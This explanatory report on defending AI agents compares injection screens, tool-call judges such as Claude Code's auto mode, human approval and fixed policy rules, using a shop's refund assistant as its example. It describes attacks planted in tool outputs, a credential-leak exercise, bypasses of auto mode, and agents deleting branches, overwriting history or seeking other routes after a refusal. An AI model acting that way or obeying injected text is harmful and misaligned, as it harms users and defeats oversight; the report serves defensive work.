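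False alarms do much less harm if the software adds a warning to flagged text instead of removing it. If a screen wrongly flags an order record and the shop's software removes it, the assistant can't issue the refund. With a warning, which adds a few dozen tokens, the assistant can still read the order number. But the main model also reads every real attack that the screen catches, so safety depends on whether it follows the warning. Anthropic also uses a separate check on the agent's actions. This check doesn't receive the tool results, so injected text in them can't mislead it.

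Anthropic's tests of its browser extension suggest that screening text can work well, but that its effectiveness depends on the implementation. The extension uses classifiers to scan all untrusted content and adjusts Claude's behaviour when they detect an attack. An adaptive automated attacker succeeded in 8.0 percent of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 without these safeguards, 7.6 percent with the original safeguards, and 1.4 percent with improved ones. Anthropic had changed both the classifiers and how the system responds when they detect an attack, so the figures don't show which change helped more.

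The shop can mix these responses. It could remove a flagged product review, since other reviews remain, but add a warning to a flagged order record.

### Speed, price and accuracy

Pattern rules, the simplest kind of screen, search for phrases common in attacks, which takes almost no time or money. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the rules in an open-source screen on 8,276 attack prompts from three benchmarks (standard test sets). The rules caught about 92 percent of attacks that explicitly overrode instructions, but only 35 to 45 percent of subtler indirect ones. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a much smaller set of rules caught only 3.5 percent of attacks. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

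Small classifiers and prompted models handle rewording better. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compares 15 classifiers and two prompted open models on the kind of text that an agent's tools return. The text came from two simulations, AgentDojo (office work, travel, banking and messaging) and τ-bench (retail and airline customer service). Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without running a language model, so every output was harmless. He then planted attacks in the data and replayed the same calls.

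The table uses Liu's results for Prompt Guard 2 86M and for the two prompted models, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters. The prices are for a 2,500-token web page.

| Screen | Added delay | Price per page | Attacks caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Negligible | Negligible | 35–45% of subtle indirect attacks | 23% of harmless prompts on security topics |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 92 ms per 512-token segment | $0.0001 | 58–69% at a 1% false positive rate | 0–0.6% of tool outputs at the default threshold |
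| Prompted small model | One call to a language model | $0.0003–$0.003 | 54–78% at a 1% false positive rate | 4–5% of τ-bench outputs at the default threshold |

CloudPrice lists hosted versions of Prompt Guard from $0.04 per million tokens. Meta measured a delay of 92 milliseconds per segment on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. Five segments take about half a second if processed one after another, but little longer than a single segment if processed in parallel. The 22M version needs 19.3 milliseconds per segment and caught 88.7 percent of attacks in Meta's own test.

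The lower price for prompted models is GPT-6 Luna's, and the higher is Claude Haiku 4.5's. At Haiku's price, screening a page costs about half as much as having Claude Sonnet 5.5 read it. Luna and Haiku are probably more capable than the two models Liu tested, so the error rates in the table may not apply to them. In Liu's test, the best dedicated classifier, from Horizon-Labs, beat the prompted models even though they had the advantage of seeing the user's request. It caught 82 percent of attacks on AgentDojo and all of those on τ-bench.

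A probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's activations. Because the main model has already computed these, a probe adds very little delay or cost, and it could be cheaper than any classifier that has to process the text itself. Probes require access to the model's internals, which most customers of a commercial model don't have. They also seem to have trouble with unfamiliar data. Liu cites a study by Fomin that trained probes on 18 datasets and found they separated attacks from harmless text less well on a dataset left out of training.

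### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the shop buys a better screen than any in the table, one that catches 95 percent of attacks at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Of the month's million requests, 1,000 contain an attack and 999,000 do not. The screen raises 950 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only 8.7 percent of its alarms are real. In general, if $a$ is the share of requests that contain an attack, $d$ the share of attacks that the screen catches and $f$ its false positive rate, then

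$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{a\,d}{a\,d + (1-a)\,f}$$

| Attacks caught | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 950 | about 500 | 66% |

Harmless requests outnumber attacks by 999 to 1, so catching every attack barely changes the share of alarms that are real. Cutting the false positive rate to a twentieth raises that share from 8.7 to 66 percent. Researchers often report detection at a 1 percent false positive rate and call it strict, but that rate would give the shop about 10,000 false alarms a month.

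Screening tool results as well as messages creates more chances for a false alarm. If a request involves five pieces of text and each has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, 4.9 percent of harmless requests will trigger at least one. Liu found that a classifier called ProtectAI v2 flagged 30 percent of harmless AgentDojo outputs, which would have stopped 69 percent of the tasks, since a typical task has three or four outputs.

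A false positive rate of 0.05 percent is also hard to verify. When a screen raises no false alarms on $n$ harmless items, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95 percent confidence. The Horizon-Labs classifier raised none on Liu's 339 AgentDojo outputs, so its true rate there could be as high as about 0.9 percent. On τ-bench, its false positive rate was 0.7 percent. To support a claim of 0.05 percent, the shop would need around 6,000 harmless items with no false alarms. It handles that many requests in a few hours, so it could collect the sample by running the screen without blocking. Someone would then have to read the flagged items to find out which were real attacks.

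### Harmless text that resembles an attack

False alarms concentrate on harmless text that shares words or structure with attacks. Shire and Kim collected 1,472 harmless prompts on subjects such as computer security, system prompts and the behaviour of AI models. They took 872 from public collections of conversations and instructions, and wrote the other 600 to be especially confusing.

The best classifier tested had an F1 score of 0.988 out of 1 on ordinary test data. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. But the same classifier flagged 31 percent of the harmless prompts from public collections and 48 percent of the purpose-written ones. Even the simple pattern rules, which missed nearly every attack, flagged 23 percent of all the harmless prompts.

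Raising the threshold did not solve the problem. In one training run, the classifier gave 32 percent of these harmless prompts a score of at least 0.9 and 63 percent a score of at most 0.1, so a slightly higher threshold would release few of the falsely flagged prompts. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on three types of classifier, each trained five times. No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging 10 percent or less of the public prompts. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the purpose-written prompts but left many on the public ones.

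These prompts were a stress test. An ordinary shop would see far fewer like them, though a software company's help desk might see them every day. But some trigger words are common everywhere, and a customer may well write "please ignore my last message, I found the order number". *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on *NotInject*, a test set of harmless prompts containing such words. One safety classifier, Granite, flagged 1.77 percent of prompts with one trigger word and 10.62 percent of those with three. Another, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none, so a classifier can avoid these false alarms.

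Even without a separate screen, a main model trained to resist injections can also mistake harmless text for an attack. In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a model trained with the StruQ method refused about 70 percent of 61 harmless samples containing words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass". One sample was a sentence from software documentation about how to ignore whitespace differences.

Some false alarms have no obvious trigger. PIGuard, a classifier from 2025, gave the maximum score of 1.00 to "Password updated," the confirmation a tool returned after an AgentDojo task changed a password. Part of the problem is the format in which tools return data. Removing the field names from AgentDojo outputs, so that PIGuard saw only the values, reduced its false positive rate from 20 to 6.7 percent with almost no loss of detection at the default threshold. Another classifier, Sheltron, had a false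 alarm rate of 85.6 percent on τ-bench, which fell to 4.4 percent when its input specified that the text was a tool result.

Wrapping can also make a classifier flag harmless text. When Shire and Kim put harmless security-related prompts in JSON, padded them with other text or added an official-looking opening, their best classifier flagged 81 percent of them. A developer who follows Anthropic's advice to quote untrusted text in JSON should therefore screen the raw text before quoting it.

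### Why benchmark results overstate protection

At a false positive rate of 1 percent, Prompt Guard 2 86M caught 97.5 percent of attacks in Meta's own test. At the same rate in Liu's tests, it caught 69 percent on AgentDojo and 58 percent on τ-bench. Meta tested the classifier on different datasets from those it used for training, but its test covered direct attacks in prompts, while Liu planted attacks inside tool outputs.

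PIGuard had a much larger gap between benchmarks. It caught 95 percent of attacks on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code with planted instructions, and ranked first of all the classifiers. On AgentDojo it caught 2 percent. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 BIPIA inputs. These didn't include the attacks used in the test, but the test attacks came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of documents.

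Training on the attacks mattered less than training on text similar to what surrounded them. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52 percent of the attacks that were in its training data and 56 percent of those that were not. The Horizon-Labs classifier was trained on none of these attacks, but its training data included documents and tool responses with planted instructions, and it did best on both agent simulations. A company should therefore test a screen on its own tool outputs and prefer one trained on similar text. Companies that use commercial services such as Prompt Shields have even more reason to run this test, because Liu did not include those services.

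Testing with fixed attacks also makes a screen look better than it would against a real attacker, who can change whatever the screen catches. Researchers who adapted their attacks to the defence have defeated most published defences. Munirathinam adapted attacks to two of his own detectors in separate tests. The first went from catching 19 of 20 attacks to none, and the second from catching all of them to none. His full set of detectors still caught all 20 of the attacks altered to evade the second detector, which is some evidence for combining different kinds of screens, though the sample is tiny.

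Some attacks contain nothing that a screen for injected instructions could detect. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in which a tester tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included instructions to send credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the user and did not try to override anything, so a classifier had no conflict to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the files and network addresses available to the agent would have helped.

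### One attempt and a hundred attempts

Screens are only part of the defence, since the main model ignores many of the injections that reach it. Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded in roughly 0.1 percent of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 in Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. When attackers had 100 adaptive attempts, their success rate was around 5 to 6 percent. The single-attempt figure alone therefore understates the risk from attackers who keep trying.

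If every attempt had an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

At 0.1 percent per attempt, the formula gives 9.5 percent after 100 attempts, somewhat more than Anthropic measured. The gap is much larger for an older model, Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded in 4.7 percent of single attempts, 33.6 percent of cases after ten attempts and 63 percent after 100. The formula predicts 38 percent after ten and 99 percent after 100. This is probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts soon succeed on the easy ones and keep failing on the hard ones. Even when the average success rate is low, a persistent attacker can therefore succeed nearly every time on a few tasks.

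An attack's success also depends heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. After 200 attempts, at least one had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

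Later models have better results, though companies use different tests. According to VentureBeat, the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the developer's report on the model's tests and risks) shows that attacks on a browser agent succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. These figures are for the model with extended reasoning on. With reasoning off and safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. Anthropic reports that the newer Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

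OpenAI updated its GPT-5.6 system card on August 3, 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05 percent of direct attacks succeeded against the Sol version. An automated attacker that OpenAI had trained for the purpose generated these attacks. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna. The figures for Google are older. The Decoder reports success rates as high as 92 percent for a group of models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. All three companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

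The OpenAI figures suggest that the shop should worry more about product reviews and incoming emails than about what customers type. In a browser, at least, the Opus 4.8 figures suggest that safeguards around a model can matter more than the model's own resistance. Neither company's numbers measure the chance of a successful attack on a real business, which also depends on how often attackers try and what the tools allow.

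A company can also limit the number of attempts. Anthropic advises developers to slow down or ban users who repeatedly trigger the same refusals. If each independent attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, an attacker who gets 50 attempts has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Suspending the account after five attempts cuts that to about 10 percent. Such limits work less well against indirect injection, because someone who plants instructions in product reviews can post them under many names and doesn't need to talk to the assistant.

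## Judging each tool call before it runs

An injected instruction in a product review does no harm until the assistant acts on it. A judge reads each proposed tool call before the software runs it, so it can stop attacks that every text screen missed and mistakes that involve no attacker.

The judge has to decide whether the user authorised the action, its arguments and its consequences. Suppose the customer with the broken kettle asks for a refund. If the assistant proposes an email to a stranger, the action is wrong. If it proposes a $400 refund, the action is right but the amount is wrong. A $40 refund looks correct, but it would still be wrong if a fault in the shop's refund function also closed the customer's account, and the judge couldn't tell that from the call.

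### Calls that have nothing to do with the request

OpenAI's Guardrails library includes a judge for the easiest of these cases. *Prompt Injection Detection* gives an example in which a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, and the assistant proposes both a weather lookup and a transfer of $1,000 to an unknown recipient. The judge compares the calls with the user's goal and returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that the assistant has strayed from it. In the sample configuration, the tripwire triggers at 0.7. The transfer triggers it because it is unrelated to the weather. The same check also covers tool results, and would flag a weather report that included the user's bank balance.

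OpenAI tested the judge on 1,000 synthetic records of conversations with tool calls, half of which contained a misaligned action. The table shows how many of the misaligned actions each model caught at a 1 percent false positive rate, and how long it took.

| Judge model | Misaligned cases caught | Median delay | Slowest 5% of checks take at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0% | 1.2 s | 2.5 s |
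| GPT-4.1 mini (default) | 98.6% | 1.5 s | 2.6 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 1.7 s | 2.3 s |
| GPT-5 | 99.8% | 4.0 s | 6.7 s |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.8% | 5.9 s | 9.0 s |
| GPT-5 nano | 99.6% | 5.9 s | 10.1 s |

All six models date from 2025, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. The fastest model was useless at this false positive rate, but one that took a third of a second longer was nearly as accurate as the best. The GPT-5 models took two to four seconds longer than GPT-4.1 and caught no more. GPT-5 nano, the smallest of them, was slower than GPT-5, so a smaller judge isn't necessarily faster. With three tool calls in a row, the default model would add about 4.5 seconds to a customer's wait and GPT-5 nano almost 18.

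These scores are weak evidence of how well the judge would work in a real shop. Because half the test cases were bad, 99 percent of the default model's alarms were correct. As with the injection screens, that share would drop to about 9 percent if only one call in 1,000 were bad. The test also had 500 harmless records, too few to confirm a false positive rate much below 0.6 percent.

The synthetic cases were probably easy as well. In one, the user asks for a meeting with a colleague and the assistant also fetches the user's bank accounts. OpenAI designed the check not to flag related actions that help with the user's goal, even when they are a poor choice. A $400 refund for a $40 kettle is closely related to the customer's goal, so a near-perfect score on bank accounts and calendar entries is no reason to expect the judge to stop the refund.

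### Which calls Claude Code sends to its judge

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and it originally asked for approval before doing either. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a judge replaces most of these requests. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August, and by November 12 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

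Anthropic designed the judge mainly to stop what it calls overeager behaviour, where an agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches (separate lines of work in a shared code repository), and another that tried to alter a production database. The judge also covers injected instructions, since it blocks a dangerous action whatever caused it.

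Many calls never reach the judge. Users and administrators can write rules that always deny a call or always require a person's approval, and these apply first, as Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains. A fixed list then allows tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches. Edits to files inside the project folder are also allowed, because a programmer can review them and restore the old version. The judge checks the remaining calls, including shell commands, web fetches, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. Auto mode ignores user rules such as those that allow any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the judge.

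The judge works in two stages. The first reads the transcript and outputs a single token, yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the call, the second stage reads the same transcript and reasons step by step before deciding. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so nearly all of the second stage's input comes from the cache. A later section gives the cost formula for two-stage screening.

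The judge is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses to do on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than a request to act. More than twenty default rules block actions such as destroying data, sending it outside, switching off logging or skipping a review of shared code. A few exceptions allow routine work, such as installing packages that the project already lists.

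### What the judge reads and what it doesn't

Auto mode's judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the software removes the tool results first. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address, the judge never reads the file, but it does read the command that would send them. The software also removes the agent's own prose, which might contain a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier.

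In Anthropic's tests, including the prose and tool results made the judge worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read. Removing the user's messages along with the prose and tool results gave the lowest miss rate, but the judge then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Because of these omissions, if an agent proposes to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the judge can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. At the shop, a judge of this kind would receive the customer's complaint and a proposed refund of $400, but not the order record with the price of the kettle. A line of code that compares the refund with the order total would work better, and the next section covers such rules.

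OpenAI made a different choice for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that would cross the boundary of a restricted environment. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), this reviewer also receives the working agent's messages and can open files, such as a test script, before it decides. It can therefore learn more about what a command will do, but it also reads more text that an attacker or a mistaken agent may have written.

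According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the judge now also receives information on whether the destination of a code upload is public or private, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It gets this information without having to read the agent's account.

When the main agent delegates a task to a second agent, the main agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so everything the second agent does would look authorised. Claude Code therefore runs the judge at the handover and again when the results come back.

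### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic measured each stage on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

On real traffic, the second stage cleared about 810 of roughly 850 false alarms. But because it can only release calls that the first stage flagged, it could only add misses, which more than doubled among the overeager actions.

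The second stage is worth having when dangerous calls are rare. With the shop's invented costs of $5 for a false alarm and $500 for a harmful action, that means fewer than about one call in 130. A false alarm in auto mode is much less serious than a lost customer, so dangerous calls would have to be rarer still for the second stage to be worth having there.

The 17 percent miss rate is much less certain than the 0.4 percent because it comes from about nine misses out of 52 actions, which is compatible with a true rate between 9 and 30 percent. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

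In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code. The agent tried to overwrite the project's history, and the judge took the request as permission. In other cases, the judge treated a user's earlier approval of something similar as standing permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the judge's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version that helped outweighed the benefits.

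### Why a blocked call goes back to the agent

Even a false positive rate of 0.4 percent adds up over a long session. If a session contains 20 judged calls, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1 - 0.004)^{20} \approx 7.7\%$$

and with 100 calls it is 33 percent. If each false alarm ended the session, one in thirteen sessions of 20 calls would fail for no good reason. Claude Code instead returns the refusal to the agent as a tool result, with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. A false alarm then usually costs one retry. The software turns to the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, and if no user is present, it ends the process.

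Retries also give a dangerous action more chances to get past the judge. If the judge misses 17 percent of dangerous calls and an agent makes three independent attempts at the same harmful result, the chance that at least one gets through is 43 percent. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figure is probably lower, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for other routes after a refusal. The limit on consecutive refusals stops the agent from retrying indefinitely.

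At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10 percent of sessions include a refusal. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is effective, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent per call, about 10 percent of harmless sessions with 26 judged calls would include a refusal.

### How well people approve tool calls

Before auto mode, users reviewed tool calls themselves and approved nearly all of them. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93 percent in March 2026 and 97 percent in August. A careful reviewer would also approve most commands, because most are harmless, but Anthropic's August post reports other signs of fatigue. Users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans but only 3 percent of its individual actions, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

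Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

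| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers also became less careful, refusing about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

These are Anthropic's results about its own product, and the testers probably did worse than they would in real work, because they were in an environment built for the study with none of their own code or data at risk. Their performance also fell as the number of approval prompts grew, which suggests why such prompts fail. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it still let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through.

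Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect riskier work among people who approve by hand. The harm ratings also came from a model.

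Work from outside Anthropic supports the basic finding about fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

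People do better when prompts are few and clear. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Each prompt described the action in plain language. People who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested ones, over four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. But the actions in the two studies differ too much for a direct comparison, since many people would welcome a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

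In another group, a model reviewed each action first and passed doubtful ones to the user. The model escalated all seven unrequested actions, but users blocked only 53.9 percent of them. This was slightly less than in the group that reviewed every action, though users answered only 10 prompts instead of 18. When a judge escalates an action, blocking it therefore depends on the user's decision. Auto mode avoids this for most refusals by sending them back to the agent.

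### How the judges hold up against attackers

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against indirect prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one ten times, for 720 attempts per model. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded |
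|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models with no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The first two rows give almost no evidence about the judge, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. If the average covers the same three Claude models, 0.09 percent is two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had only two attacks left to stop. In this test, the evidence that a judge helps comes from OpenAI's product, where successful attacks were about two-thirds lower with Auto-review.

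Anthropic states several limits. Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models it tested. It also used its own browser connection for both agents, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The ten runs of each scenario are also not independent. If all 720 attempts were independent, the absence of any successes would mean the true success rate was very likely below 0.4 percent. But if every run of a scenario had the same outcome, there would be only 72 independent attempts, and the rate could be as high as 4 percent.

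Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran a second outside test, which focused on the judge itself. It inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some of those that got through. Anthropic then improved the judge, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those that the old version had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

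Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and later tests supported his caution. In August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code in auto mode to run an attacker's program in 60 to 80 percent of runs, testing three variants five times each, according to Хакер's *Исследователь обошел защиту Claude Code, попросив ИИ пересказать содержание сайта* (2026). In a few runs the agent noticed the problem and tried to stop the program, but auto mode blocked its command, as Willison (2026) reports. Willison later added a correction that the agent never followed a malicious instruction, so this was not a prompt injection in the usual sense. The attack therefore doesn't contradict the Trajectory Labs result, but it shows that harm can arrive by a route that test did not cover. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a working attack that did use injected text, against both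 auto mode and Auto-review in their standard configurations. This demonstration shows that such an attack is possible but doesn't measure how often it would work.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating it as a flaw. By his account in Хакер, the company replied that auto mode is a convenience feature that assesses risk automatically and does not guarantee protection against sophisticated injections. OpenAI's *Auto-review* also describes its reviewer as "not a deterministic security guarantee". Companies should base their plans on these descriptions rather than on the zero in the table.

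Auto mode offers the least protection when the dangerous request comes from the user. *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, reports that auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented when they put the instruction in the user's input instead of the system prompt. This happens because the judge treats the user's words as authorisation. A judge may therefore not help someone who pastes in a stranger's text, like the Anthropic employee in the previous section who gave Claude Code a prompt written by a tester. Anthropic has since added a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside, that the judge should refuse even when the user asks for them.

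### Vague requests and hidden effects

Anthropic found that its judge fails mostly when deciding whether the user consented to an action, and vague requests make that harder to decide. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode soon after its launch on 128 requests to manage software systems. The user's aim was clear in each request, but the exact target, extent or risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared the outcome of each with the correct decision.

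Auto mode let through 81 percent of the actions it should have stopped. More than a third of all actions were edits inside the project folder, and the judge never reads those edits. When the usual clean-up command was unavailable, for instance, agents often edited the underlying files to get the same effect. Even among the 160 actions the judge did read, it missed 70.3 percent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless ones.

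Ji and colleagues stress that their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because they chose ambiguous requests. Ordinary work contains fewer such requests, and Anthropic has changed the judge since April. Still, customers often write vaguely. "Can you sort out my last order?" might mean a refund, a replacement or a delivery date, and a judge can't determine from that message whether the customer authorised a particular call. The assistant could avoid the problem by asking the customer what they want before proposing any call.

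A judge that reads only the command, however carefully, can't always tell what the command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears out old build files before a program is rebuilt. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another the same command also deletes the source code, because each project has its own file defining what the command does.

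The Caper system first runs the command in an isolated copy of the agent's environment. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which network connections it attempted, then condenses this record from a median of 62.5 kilobytes to 0.9. The judge reads the condensed record together with the user's task. If the judge approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

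Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. They paired each task with a harmless version that had the same request and command.

| What the judge received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
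| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but only observation allowed the judge to distinguish the dangerous tasks from their harmless twins. In a second, larger benchmark, observation added little delay or cost. The median decision took 3.2 seconds with the report of observed effects and 3.3 without it, running the command in isolation added about half a second to an approved call, and the price rose from $0.017 to $0.019 per task.

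The researchers also ran auto mode on these tasks, with another company's model as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. Harm occurred in 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks. When they replaced auto mode's judge with Caper and kept both models, the rate fell to 6.9 percent. The difference shows how much evidence about effects helps a judge, though the 62.7 percent figure doesn't measure the product Anthropic sells.

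Caper works because a computer can restore deleted files. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, so the researchers switched off network access during the trial run. The shop could not try out a refund this way unless its payment provider offered a test mode. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the trial run, and a malicious program might do nothing harmful until the trial run ends.

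### Calls that don't need a judge

A judge adds a second or more to every call it reads, so it makes sense to skip the judge for calls that can't do damage. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), a set of guardrails from Oracle, does this only if the developer has explicitly marked every proposed call as read-only. If the mark is missing or malformed on even one call in a batch, the judge runs. The software never infers from a tool's name that it is safe.

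The saving can be large. Suppose each of the shop's million monthly requests involves two order lookups, and one request in fifty also leads to a refund and an email. At $0.002 per check, judging every call would cost $4,080 a month, while judging only the refunds and emails would cost $80. With a judge as fast as OpenAI's default, skipping the lookups would also cut customers' wait by about three seconds.

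When MAS-Guard's judge flags a call, the software asks the user to confirm it, so the approval rates in Yan's study apply here too. The judge checks whether the action fits the user's intention, and allows the call when this is unclear. It does not check whether the arguments are correct, the destination is authorised or the call follows the company's rules. In the shop's case, it might stop an unrequested refund but not a refund of the wrong amount.

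Across six benchmarks, MAS-Guard reduced the success rate of attacks on an assistant using GPT-5.6 Terra from 27.1 to 4.8 percent, while performance on harmless tasks fell only from 50.0 to 48.4 percent. Kachuee and colleagues did not measure how much of the reduction came from the judge. The full system also includes two injection screens and rules about which agents may exchange which information. Without those rules, attacks succeeded 7.8 percent of the time.

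A read-only call can still do harm by exposing information. Two of the seven unrequested actions in Yan's study only read bank transactions or private messages, so a rule that exempts all reads would have let both through unchecked. Claude Code exempts file reads but sends web fetches to the judge. The shop could safely exempt its order lookup if the function itself refused to return other customers' orders.

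## Fixed rules and isolation that limit what tools can do

Fixed rules allow or block a tool call based on facts such as who is logged in, what an order cost and where a message is going. Persuasive text in the context can't override them because it isn't part of what they check. Their weakness is that someone has to specify in advance what the assistant may do.

### A rule for the refund tool

The safest starting point is to deny every tool call unless a rule explicitly allows it. Specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, call this the most critical design pattern for securing agents, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. They recommend running the rules on a policy engine, such as Cedar or Open Policy Agent, which stores them outside the assistant's own code and evaluates them on every call.

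The shop's rule for refunds could look like this:

```
refund(order, amount)
  deny       unless order.customer = logged-in customer
  deny       unless 0 < amount <= order.paid - order.refunded
  ask staff  if amount > $100
  allow      otherwise
```

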